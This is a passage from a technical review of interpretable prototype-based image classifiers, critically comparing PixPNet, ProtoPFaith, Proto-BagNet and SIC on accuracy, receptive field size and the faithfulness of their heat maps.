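Carmichael and colleagues looked for a "Goldilocks" zone, where the receptive field is small enough to show a recognisable part but large enough for accurate classification. They took pretrained networks from several families, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and cut each at various intermediate layers. They added a simple classifier to each shortened network and trained it for ten epochs on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They chose backbones from those with the best accuracy for their receptive field.

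PixPNet also simplifies the classification layer by scoring each class as the unweighted sum of its ten prototypes' similarity scores. On the bird dataset, fully explaining one class score takes ten numbers in PixPNet, compared with 4,000 in ProtoPNet, which has a similarity and a weight for each of 2,000 prototypes. The change also removes a separate training stage of up to 100 epochs. However, a strong match with another species' prototype no longer counts against a class.

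PixPNet differs from ProtoPNet in other ways too, so comparing the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of the receptive field. PixPNet uses cosine distance, which ignores vector length, and it avoids duplicate prototypes during projection. Its published settings give zero weight to the two losses that ProtoPNet uses to pull images towards their own class's prototypes and away from those of other classes.

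### Accuracy and the size of the field

The table gives PixPNet's accuracy with different backbones, averaged over ten training runs. Carmichael and colleagues published results on cars for only four of these backbones.

| Backbone and last layer kept | Mean receptive field (%) | Accuracy, birds (%) | Accuracy, cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling | 8.3 | 72.9 | – |
| VGG13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 75.3 | – |
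| VGG16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 | 80.1 |
| VGG19, fourth pooling | 22.8 | 77.1 | – |
| VGG13, fifth pooling | 33.5 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| VGG16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet50, third stage | 69.9 | 80.1 | – |
| VGG19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100 | 81.8 | – |

On a conference poster, Carmichael and colleagues describe a trade-off in PixPNet between accuracy and precise localisation. Reducing the mean field from 70.4% to 9.7% of the image lowers accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on birds, and reducing it to 15.7% lowers accuracy by 6.4 points on cars. Elsewhere they say that PixPNet gains interpretability "with very little penalty in accuracy". That is true of VGG16 with all five pooling layers, which is only 0.3 points less accurate than VGG19 on birds and 1.5 on cars, but its mean field still covers half the image.

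Accuracy depends on more than the size of the receptive field. A ResNet18 cut after its second stage has a mean receptive field of 15.4%, almost the same as VGG16 cut after its fourth pooling layer, but its accuracy on birds is 57.2%, compared with 76.4% for VGG16. Cutting a backbone shrinks the receptive field but also removes layers of processing, so some of the loss may come from the missing layers. If so, a network designed from the start to have small receptive fields might lose less accuracy.

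PixPNet's lead over ProtoPNet depends on versions that limit the receptive field little or not at all. Its best result on birds, 81.8%, is higher than the 80.2% listed for ProtoPNet, but it comes from the ResNeXt backbone, in which every cell can depend on the entire image. By Carmichael and colleagues' standard, this version doesn't localise to image parts, although their table lists it as doing so. The VGG19 version keeps the same layers as ProtoPNet with VGG19, so only its visualisation is more faithful. On cars, it reaches 86.4%, below ProtoPNet's 87.4%, which contradicts the poster's claim that PixPNet is more accurate on both datasets. The versions with the smallest fields in each comparison trail ProtoPNet by about 7 points on birds and cars.

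These gaps may well exaggerate the loss in accuracy, because PixPNet was evaluated more strictly. The ProtoPNet results come from photographs cropped to the bird or car, while Carmichael and colleagues used uncropped ones. They also found that ProtoPNet's code saves a copy of the network when its accuracy on the test images exceeds a target. Choosing among these copies inflates the reported accuracy, because the test images no longer measure performance on unseen data. According to Carmichael and colleagues, none of the ProtoPNet successors they reviewed uses a separate validation set in its published code. For PixPNet, they set aside a tenth of the data for validation and used only that part to tune the network.

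Comparisons on uncropped photographs are fairer. ST-ProtoPNet, a successor that learns two kinds of prototype, scored 80.6% on birds with a backbone whose cells can depend on the whole image. On cars, three such networks scored between 85.3% and 87.3%. PixPNet with VGG19 is close to both results. Carmichael and colleagues do not report a direct measurement of the accuracy lost by limiting what each prototype can see, which would require training ProtoPNet on uncropped images with the same validation procedure.

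### Restoring the score pixel by pixel

To compare the drawings, Carmichael and colleagues used Gautam and colleagues' relevance ordering test, which copies pixels from a photograph into random noise in order of their heat map ranking. They reported the area under the curve of recovered similarity, where 1 means that the score equals its original value on average over the test, and the percentage of pixels needed to restore the original score.

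| Backbone and last layer kept | Mean field (%) | Area: upsampling | Area: PixPNet | Pixels needed: upsampling (%) | Pixels needed: PixPNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling | 9.7 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 84.1 | 13.0 |
| VGG16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| VGG16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 55.5 | 32.0 |
| Wide ResNet50, third stage | 69.9 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 39.6 | 13.0 |
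| VGG19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 92.9 | 43.4 |
| ResNet18, second stage | 15.4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 96.8 | 4.1 |
| ResNet50, third stage | 69.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 97.8 | 72.8 |

PixPNet's drawing did better than upsampling on both measures with all ten backbones in the study. Its advantage in area was moderate, between 0.07 and 0.16. The percentages make the advantage look much larger because they depend on when the last fraction of the score returns. With VGG13, for example, upsampling needed 84.1% of the pixels, but its area of 0.88 means that most of the score had returned much earlier.

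PRP gave mixed results. Carmichael and colleagues could test it only on the two ResNets, because its code supports no other family. Its area was 0.95 with ResNet18, close to PixPNet's 0.98, but 0.34 with ResNet50, which was worse than upsampling. Xu-Darme and colleagues had found PRP better than upsampling with a full ResNet50, but they deleted only the 2% of pixels that it ranked highest. The results may differ because PRP finds the most important pixels but ranks the rest badly, though the shortened backbone may also explain the difference.

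Carmichael and colleagues argue that if a network's mean field is 25%, a faithful heat map should restore the score by the time 25% of the pixels are back. Three of the ten backbones needed a larger share of the pixels than their mean field. VGG13 with four pooling layers needed 13.0% with a mean field of 9.7%, VGG11 needed 11.2% with 8.3%, and ResNet50 needed 72.8% with 69.8%.

The rule fails partly because cells away from the edges have larger fields than average. Overlapping fields are another likely cause. In a square field, PixPNet's weight at the corners is about 0.78, so if a second cell has more than 78% of the best similarity, some of its pixels will rank above those corners. The test then adds pixels outside the best cell's field before it has added all the pixels inside it.

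### Possible influence and actual influence

The wide ResNet50 recovered its score with only 13.0% of the pixels, although its average cell can depend on 69.9% of the image. This complicates the claim that prototypes "localise to the entire image", which concerns the pixels that could affect a match. Much of the receptive field may have little effect in practice. Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion results also suggest this, since blacking out about 7% of the pixels removed 80% of a match's similarity in ProtoPNet with VGG19.

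The recovery test doesn't measure the exact extent of the influence either. VGG16's area of 1.02 means that partly restored photographs sometimes scored higher than the complete one. Restoring the remaining pixels must then have lowered the score, so those pixels also influenced it, but the test counts the score as recovered without them.

Carmichael and colleagues argue that attribution within a receptive field cannot be verified, so they prefer to show the whole field. Yet they weight the pixels inside it with a Gaussian, which comes from earlier work on effective receptive fields. Their Gaussian is as wide as the field itself, whereas the rough calculation for VGG19 in the first section gave a standard deviation of 31 pixels in a field of 268. PixPNet's weights are therefore much flatter than the theory suggests.

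The Gaussian mainly breaks ties. Without it, a cell would give the same value to every pixel in its field, and the recovery test would have to add those pixels in an arbitrary order. Carmichael and colleagues report that the weighting barely changes how the heat maps look but improves the test results, especially for large fields. Some of PixPNet's advantage over upsampling therefore comes from assuming that pixels near the centre of the field matter more, rather than from the exact field boundaries.

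The assumption is least convincing near the edges of the image. For a corner cell in VGG19, a symmetrical Gaussian over the clipped field peaks at (75, 75), but the full field is centred at (16, 16). If influence declines with distance from that point, PixPNet puts the brightest colour in the wrong place.

This shift towards the middle may also have affected a second set of tests, which use the bird parts annotated in CUB-200-2011. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that land on the same part in at least 80% of a class's images. Stability is the percentage of cases in which the parts under a prototype stay the same after noise is added to the image. Both tests use a 72 × 72 pixel window centred on the region that the drawing marks.

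PixPNet's drawing method raised stability by 17 to 19 points for the three backbones with mean receptive fields of about 70% of the image, by 9 points for the one at 52.5%, and by 1 to 4 points for the six with smaller fields. This could be because the centres of large fields lie close together. In VGG19, the seven fields along one side have centres between pixels 75 and 149, while the cells are centred between 16 and 208, so the window moves little even if noise makes a different cell the best match. If every field covered the whole image, the window would never move, and stability would be perfect however badly the network localised its evidence.

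The gains in consistency are harder to dismiss, because they are largest for smaller receptive fields. With VGG13 cut after the fourth pooling layer, consistency rose from 48.1% to 66.9%, probably because PixPNet marks the single best cell, while the old box can stretch across several peaks. With ResNet50, however, upsampling was more consistent (53.5% against 47.9%), so Carmichael and colleagues overstate their results when they say their drawing is better across all backbones.

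PixPNet's strongest point is a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing heat maps. A change outside the receptive field of the best-matching cell cannot lower that cell's similarity, so it cannot lower the prototype's score. It can only raise the score, by creating a better match elsewhere. Sacha and colleagues' attack would therefore fail if it had to leave the whole receptive field unchanged. The same guarantee holds for ProtoPNet, but its receptive fields usually cover the entire image.

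### Small fields in medical images

Researchers have applied the same idea to images where the evidence is small or consists of texture. In *Delving into the Explainability of Prototype-Based CNN for Biological Cell Analysis*, Blanchard, Delézay and colleagues studied how an inflammatory protein changes cells from the blood-brain barrier. They knew which cultures had received the protein, but not which individual cells had reacted to it.

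Blanchard and colleagues' network was 83.9% accurate with a DenseNet-121 backbone, whose receptive field is larger than the images, and 77.5% accurate with VGG-11, whose receptive field is 150 × 150 pixels. They accepted the lower accuracy because a patch of that size showed one texture, whereas a DenseNet-121 patch would have been the whole image. These figures give only a rough measure of the loss in accuracy because some labels were wrong. A treated cell that had not reacted still counted as affected.

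Accuracy rose to 89.8% when Blanchard and colleagues fixed each prototype's weight in the classification layer at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other. They do not say which backbone this network used.

Small patches can also be hard to interpret. Blanchard and colleagues found that one example of a prototype was sometimes not enough, so they combined the 20 closest patches from the training images into a mosaic. The mosaics showed a fairly uniform texture in untreated cells and a grainier, higher-contrast texture in treated cells.

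Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, limited the receptive field much further. Their Proto-BagNet detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 × 496 pixels. Its backbone is a BagNet, a variant of ResNet that replaces most 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which keeps the receptive field small even with many layers. Each cell depends on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, or 0.4% of the scan. A prototype's score is the average of its five best matches, because drusen can appear in several places.

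The results on 498 test scans suggest that small receptive fields alone need not reduce accuracy much. A BagNet without prototypes was 98.8% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Proto-BagNet reached 96.8%, while ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 reached 99.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable, but by their recall figures Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen and ProtoPNet missed one. In their reply to reviewers, they attribute the lower accuracy to loss terms they added to make the prototypes easier to interpret. The plain BagNet's high accuracy supports this explanation. However, drusen detection is an easy test, and recognizing birds may require more context.

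Djoumessi and colleagues then masked everything in each test scan except the five best patches for each prototype. The network separated healthy from diseased scans almost exactly as well as before. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks diseased scans above healthy ones, was 0.9918 instead of 0.9916. The architecture leads us to expect this, because only those patches enter the score unless masking creates a better match elsewhere. A reviewer pointed out that the paper doesn't report the same figures for ProtoPNet, so the test doesn't measure any improvement over ProtoPNet.

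The patches also made medical sense. On 40 scans with drusen, an ophthalmologist's markings overlapped with 84% of the patches that the disease prototypes selected. She could also describe each of the five disease prototypes from its patch alone. These results depend on choosing a receptive field that suits the evidence. Djoumessi and colleagues chose 33 pixels because drusen fit in a patch that size, and left the effect of other sizes to future work.

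Even with receptive fields this small, how a match is drawn on the image still matters. When Djoumessi and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's percentile rule to Proto-BagNet, the box covered the entire retina because the high similarities were scattered across it. Blanchard and colleagues saw the same problem in their cell images, where the box enclosed almost the whole cell. In both studies, drawing the receptive field around the best match instead gave a small patch that contained everything the match could depend on.

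Shortening the backbone would not limit how much of the image each prototype can see in a standard vision transformer, because attention spans the whole image from the first layer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) aims for a similar guarantee in transformers by making each term in a class score depend only on the patches credited with that term.

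## ProtoPFaith: Shapley values in place of upsampling

Carmichael and colleagues drew the whole receptive field because they thought nobody could verify how much each pixel inside it contributes. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) instead assigns a contribution to each pixel. It starts from axioms that any reasonable way of assigning contributions should satisfy, and shows that ProtoPNet's heat map violates several of them. Its replacement, ProtoPFaith, estimates each pixel's Shapley value, a measure from game theory proven to satisfy them all.

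Wolf and colleagues call a map faithful if it satisfies every axiom. This definition concerns only the method's mathematics, so it leaves open whether the map marks the pixels that matter in a real network.

### The six axioms

An attribution method assigns each pixel i of an image x a credit a_i for the network's output f(x). The credit is relative to a baseline x′, an image that stands for missing information, such as a black square. Wolf and colleagues took their axioms from earlier work, including *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

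- Completeness: the credits add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, Σ a_i = f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in pixel i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then a_i ≠ 0.
- Dummy: if f does not depend on pixel i, then a_i = 0.
- Linearity: if f = b·g + c·h, then a_i(f) = b·a_i(g) + c·a_i(h).
- Symmetry: if swapping pixels i and j never changes f, and the two pixels have equal values in x and in x′, then a_i = a_j.
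- Implementation Invariance: if f(x) = g(x) for every image, then a_i(f) = a_i(g), however the two networks compute their outputs.

### A pixel that matters but gets no credit

Wolf and colleagues prove their case against upsampling with a tiny network that applies two convolutions with 3 × 3 windows to a 3 × 3 pixel image. In each window, the top left weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The first convolution moves every value one step down and one step to the right. The second does the same but keeps only every other position, so the output is a 2 × 2 grid.

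If the top left pixel is 1 and all the others are 0, the bottom right cell of the output is 1 and the other three cells are 0. Enlarging the grid to 3 × 3 by bilinear interpolation gives this heat map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The top left pixel alone determines the output but gets 0 credit, which violates Sensitivity. The bottom right pixel affects no cell but gets the most credit, which violates Dummy. The credits add up to 2.25, but the output is only 1 higher than for a black image, which violates Completeness.

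This example improves on Carmichael and colleagues' transposed feature map because it needs only ordinary convolutions. But it is still an extreme case, and it proves only that upsampling is not guaranteed to be faithful. Wolf and colleagues go further, inferring from their heat maps that a prototype's features are "just mapped to an arbitrary position in latent space". If that were generally true, deleting an upsampled patch would affect a prototype's similarity no more than deleting random pixels. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' test on cropped birds, deleting the upsampled patch reduced the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes by about 60%, compared with 23% for random specks.

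Two further objections are weaker. Wolf and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's percentile rule violates Sensitivity because it hides pixels that have some credit, but the same objection applies to any cropped display, including a cropped map of Shapley values. They also object to the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity formula. With the logarithm, a class's output is not a weighted sum of distances, so credits for the distances do not add up to credits for the class. Assigning credit for the similarity scores instead could avoid the problem, since the final layer is linear in those scores.

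### Shapley values

A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the score when that pixel is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the image's pixels one at a time, starting from the baseline.

Suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C. The score is 0 for the baseline, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 0 with C alone. It is 5 with A and B, 2 with A and C, 1 with B and C, and 8 with all three.

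| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The averages add up to 8, as Completeness requires. C does nothing by itself, but it raises the score by 3 if A and B are already there, so it gets a credit of 1. Deleting one pixel at a time from the full image would give 7, 6 and 3, which add up to 16, twice the score, because each pixel gets full credit for effects that it produces only together with others.

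The general formula groups the orders by the set S of pixels that arrive before pixel i. If the image has n pixels and v(S) is the score with only those in S present,

ψ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of pixels. Three pixels have 8 subsets, but a 224 × 224 image has 2^50,176, so computing its exact Shapley values this way is infeasible.

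Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, also satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms do not require choosing Shapley values. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image. The two methods can give different results. For example, when the output is the smaller of two inputs and the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

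An additional axiom, continuity, favours Shapley values here. It requires almost identical inputs to receive almost identical credit, but integrated gradients switch all the credit from one input to the other when the smaller becomes the larger. Wolf and colleagues neither list continuity among their axioms nor compare ProtoPFaith with integrated gradients.

### Estimating the values in a prototype network

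ProtoPFaith approximates Shapley values with DASP, a method that Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) designed for deep networks in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. DASP averages a pixel's contribution over the number of pixels already present instead of over every order. In the example above, A adds 2 when no other pixel is present, 3 on average when one is, and 7 when both are. The average is again 4.

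For each pixel i and each number k of other pixels, DASP works as follows.

1. Treat the k pixels as a random selection, with the rest set to zero. The total input to a first-layer neuron is then a random quantity that roughly follows a bell curve. Its mean is k·m and its variance is k·v·(N − k)/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs, and m and v are the mean and variance of the products of input and weight.
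2. Carry the mean and variance through the network layer by layer, once with pixel i and once without it.
3. Subtract one mean output from the other to get the pixel's expected contribution for that k.

Averaging the results over several values of k gives the estimated Shapley value. This procedure needs a formula for the mean and variance of each layer's output. Wolf and colleagues therefore removed the logarithm from ProtoPNet, so that the final layer uses squared distances directly. They also limited the feature map's values to the range from 0 to 1 with a capped ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0 and inputs above 1 into 1.

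Let the input to a capped ReLU follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write φ and Φ for the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left, and let a = −μ/σ and b = (1 − μ)/σ. The supplement to *Keep the Faith* derives the mean output as

M = σ·[φ(a) − φ(b)] + μ·[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + 1 − Φ(b)

The variance formula in the supplement is longer, but it simplifies to

V = (μ² + σ²)·[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + μσ·φ(a) − (1 + μ)σ·φ(b) + 1 − Φ(b) − M²

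For example, if μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean output is about 0.32 and the variance about 0.16. Passing only the mean through the capped ReLU would give 0, so DASP has to propagate the variance too.

The distance to a prototype needs a similar correction. If one channel of a cell has mean μ and variance σ², and the prototype's value in that channel is p, the expected squared difference is (μ − p)² + σ². Wolf and colleagues sum this difference over the channels, then use an existing approximation for the smallest distance among the cells.

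DASP reuses the trained network's weights, but that network must have been built with both changes. Wolf and colleagues did not train equivalent networks with the logarithm for comparison, so the effect of the changes on accuracy is unknown.

### The thousandfold advantage

Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPFaith with upsampling on CUB-200-2011, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), and RSNA chest X-rays of healthy people and patients with pneumonia. They tested five backbones. They used two of these, a small ResNet and a ConvNet with the same layers but no skip connections, only on the X-rays.

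Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which summarises a deletion test. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, define it as

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average over images of Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 1 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions, starting with the pixels that the heat map ranks highest. If f is the probability of a class, it falls quickly when the heat map is good, so a higher AOPC is better.

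Wolf and colleagues use the squared distance between a prototype and its own training photograph as f. That distance starts at zero and can only rise, so the AOPC is negative and a lower value is better. They deleted pixels one at a time by setting each to zero. They tested 100 random prototypes from each bird or dog network, and all 14 from each X-ray network. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

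| Images and backbone | Balanced accuracy (%) | AOPC, upsampling | AOPC, ProtoPFaith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNeXt50 | 72.0 | −0.000446 | −3.72 | 8,300 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 69.8 | −0.000223 | −2.85 | 12,800 |
| Birds, Wide ResNet50 | 70.2 | −0.000834 | −3.08 | 3,700 |
| Dogs, ResNeXt50 | 83.4 | −0.001767 | −1.85 | 1,050 |
| Dogs, ResNet50 | 80.4 | −0.000516 | −3.01 | 5,800 |
| Dogs, Wide ResNet50 | 84.0 | −0.000717 | −3.01 | 4,200 |
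| X-rays, ConvNet | 72.6 | −0.001360 | −8.82 | 6,500 |
| X-rays, ResNet | 71.9 | −0.000012 | −31.91 | 2,700,000 |

ProtoPFaith did better in all eight networks, and Wolf and colleagues report the advantage as a factor of more than 1,000. But upsampling's AOPC is always close to zero, so small differences in it greatly change the ratio of ProtoPFaith's AOPC to upsampling's. ProtoPFaith's AOPC is 3.6 times as large for the X-ray ResNet as for the ConvNet, while the ratio is about 400 times as large. That ResNet is also a poor test case, because its training collapsed and its 14 prototypes include only three distinct ones.

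The ratio also depends on measuring distance instead of similarity. Suppose the AOPCs in the first row, with their signs reversed, are typical squared distances. In ProtoPNet's original similarity formula, with ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.000446 would lower a perfect similarity from 9.21 to 7.51, a loss of 18%. A squared distance of 3.72 would lower it to 0.24, a loss of 97%. On this scale, ProtoPFaith's advantage would be about fivefold instead of 8,300-fold.

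That estimate is rough, partly because the published formula divides the total over all prototypes and deletions by C + K + T − 1, where C is the number of classes, K the number of prototypes per class and T the number of deletions. A true average would divide by the number of prototypes times the number of deletions. If the code follows the published formula, the typical distances could be up to 100 times smaller, and the fivefold advantage could be as much as 135-fold. The ratios in the table would not change, because the same divisor applies to both methods.

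The result is convincing in direction but not in size. Wolf and colleagues don't state T, so we can't tell how much of each image they deleted. They also didn't test PRP or a random ranking. A random ranking would be an important control here too, because deleting pixels according to a pixel-level map removes scattered dots, while using an upsampled map removes a solid patch.

### What counts as a missing pixel

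DASP represents a missing pixel by zero, and the colour of zero depends on how the researchers prepared the images. They subtracted the average colour of ImageNet photographs from the bird and dog images, so zero is a brownish grey. They rescaled the X-rays to run from 0 to 1, so zero is black.

A pixel that is already black in an X-ray matches ProtoPFaith's black baseline, so adding it changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero, even if the network relies on that area being dark. The air around a patient's body is nearly black in a typical X-ray, so ProtoPFaith can hardly highlight it. Wolf and colleagues cite as an advantage that ProtoPFaith's X-ray maps lie within the torso, while the upsampled maps often mark the background, but part of this difference probably comes from the baseline.

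The choice affects the AOPC in the same way. If an upsampled map ranks black background pixels highest, the test replaces black with black and the distance stays at zero. This may explain some of upsampling's tiny scores on X-rays, but it can't explain those on birds and dogs, where few pixels are exactly the average colour.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the replacement colour can change which method has the best AOPC. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, one method scored best when they replaced pixels with the average colour, and another when they used random colours. The rankings also varied greatly from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues advise using several measures. Wolf and colleagues cite this study for the AOPC but use only that measure in their numerical comparison.

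Shapley values also have a problem with missing pixels. When pixels are added in random order, on average half the others are still missing when a given pixel is added, so its credit depends largely on how the network responds to images full of grey or black dots. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that such images, which can be very different from anything in training, might produce artefacts.

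### Approximation error and cost

Exact Shapley values satisfy the axioms, but DASP's estimates may not. DASP treats the neurons in a layer as independent, although neighbouring neurons share many pixels. This can break Implementation Invariance. For example, a network can pass on a number x directly or compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, DASP carries forward a variance of 1 in the direct version and about 0.68 in the ReLU version, which can lead to different credits after later layers.

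Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on a network with 18 inputs, where they could compute the exact Shapley values, and on DNA sequences and 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where they approximated the values by extensive sampling. DASP was more accurate than fast gradient-based methods. Random sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but it needed far more evaluations of the network.

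Wolf and colleagues applied DASP to much deeper networks and images with 50,176 pixels, but don't report its error there. They could have checked Completeness easily. The credits should add up to the difference between the distances for the photograph and for a blank image, and computing that difference takes only two runs of the network.

ProtoPFaith takes about 90 minutes per image on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Gautam and colleagues produced a PRP map in 0.71 seconds. ProtoPFaith uses 32 network evaluations per input feature, or about 1.6 million per image if each pixel counts as one feature, whereas integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300. Explaining the training photographs behind all 1,000 prototypes of a bird network could take about two months on one GPU, which limits ProtoPFaith to occasional audits.

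Some Shapley methods reduce computation by not treating every pixel separately. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns Shapley values to units other than single pixels, and its results on tests that delete or restore parts of an image did not improve noticeably beyond 1,024 sampled combinations.

### Whether the maps help a reader

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. On birds, the maps highlight contours and parts such as the head, tail or beak, but also large areas of background. Credit spreads over so much of the image that the researchers could no longer crop a patch to represent a prototype. Users therefore lose the pair of matching patches that made "this looks like that" easy to understand.

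Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image. This is possible because their backbones have large receptive fields, but the spread in the Shapley maps could also come from approximation error or from the network's response to images with many pixels removed. The spread is also compatible with Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that a match loses most of its similarity when a few per cent of the pixels are removed, since a Shapley map can assign most of the credit to a few pixels and a little to thousands of others.

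The axioms do little to make a map informative. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map that gives every pixel the same credit can satisfy several proposed axioms and still be useless. If each pixel gets an equal share of f(x) − f(x′), the map satisfies five of the six axioms Wolf and colleagues list. It fails only Dummy, which applies only to pixels with no effect, and there may be none in a network whose cells can depend on the entire image.

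ProtoPFaith is therefore more useful to a developer checking a network than to someone who wants to know why the network classified a bird as a woodpecker. Wolf and colleagues left to future work the problem of making maps both faithful and understandable. Three of them later helped develop a classifier that needs no such approximation, described in *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025).

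## Networks with an exact map back to the image: SIC and invertible models

ProtoPFaith is slow because it has to estimate how an ordinary network's score divides among the pixels. Two newer designs, SIC and ProtoFlow, build a mapping back to the pixels into the network. SIC's layers combine into a single set of weights for an image, one per pixel value, which shows what each pixel contributed. ProtoFlow's network can also run backwards to turn a stored prototype into a picture. Neither classifier relies on a small grid of similarities.

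### B-cos layers

An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. This sum equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 and raising the cosine to a power B. If x is the input, ŵ the weight vector and c the cosine of the angle between them,

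B-cos(x; ŵ) = ‖x‖ · |c|^B · sign(c) = |c|^(B−1) · (ŵ · x)

The first form shows that the output can't exceed the length of the input, and equals it only if the input and the weights point in the same direction. At an angle of 60°, the output is half the maximum with B = 1 and a quarter with B = 2. Training raises the score of the correct class, so the weights turn towards patterns typical of that class. *COMIX* (2025), which presents another prototype-based method, describes this alignment as a training objective, not a by-product.

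The second form is an ordinary weighted sum multiplied by a single number. A B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows have been rescaled to suit that input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives one matrix for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x) · x

For a single output, the contribution of input i is W(x)_i · x_i. The contributions add up to the output only if the network has no bias terms, which would add amounts that belong to no pixel. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) removed bias terms from every layer of their convolutional networks in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*.

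Each pixel enters the network as six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and one minus each of these. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never receive credit. ProtoPFaith has this problem with the dark areas of X-rays.

Suppose B is 2 and an image has two pixels, simplified to one number each, with values 3 and 4. The image's length is then 5. Neuron P has weights (1, 0) and neuron Q has weights (0.6, 0.8). The output neuron takes P and Q as inputs, with weights 0.6 and 0.8.

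| Neuron | Weighted sum | Cosine | Output | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 and 0 |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Output neuron | 5.08 | 0.956 | 4.86 | 0.574 and 0.765 |

The first pixel's combined weight is 0.574 × 0.6 + 0.765 × 0.6 = 0.803, and the second pixel's is 0.765 × 0.8 = 0.612. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives contributions of 2.41 and 2.45, which add up to 4.86.

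Gradient times input gives exact sums in a ReLU network without bias terms, as in B-cos networks, but Böhle and colleagues point out that the resulting maps are hard to read and do poorly in tests. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, raising B from 1 to 2.5 placed credit on the right object far more often, although the sums were exact throughout, and lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 92.4%.

### SIC's support vectors

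SIC turns a whole image into one vector of 128 numbers and compares it with three *support vectors* per class. Each support vector is the vector of a whole training photograph, so SIC has no prototypes of parts.

1. A B-cos backbone turns the image into a vector, and a ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. Call the result f.
2. The similarity to each support vector v is another B-cos transform with B = 2, which equals ‖f‖ · cos²(f, v).
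3. The score of a class is a fixed constant plus the sum of its three similarities, each divided by a constant T.

For example, if f has length 50, T is 10 and the cosines are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the three support vectors add 4.05, 1.8 and 0.45 to the class score.

During training, Wolf and colleagues use randomly chosen training images as the support. After each epoch, they group each class's vectors into three clusters and keep the image whose vector is nearest the centre of each cluster. Every support vector therefore comes from a real image, as ProtoPNet's prototypes do after projection.

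SIC highlights the pixels in the test image that raised the class score and the pixels in each support photograph that produced its vector. It computes these maps separately, so they don't link regions of the test image to regions of a support photograph. If both maps highlight a beak, the user has to infer that the beaks matched.

The maps can still show what a network has learned. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, the map for one "TV/monitor" support photograph included the keyboard, and the map for one "person" photograph had strong contributions from two ceiling lights. The network only just classified a photograph showing half a cat's face as a cat. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the network looks for two eyes, because the support maps highlighted both. That is plausible, but they don't report testing it, for example by covering one eye in photographs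 that showed two.

The picture shown to the user is also less exact than the numbers it is based on. It leaves out pixels with negative contributions, and its opacity depends on the size of the weights rather than the contributions, so the visible pixels don't add up to the score.

### Exact attribution and local dependence

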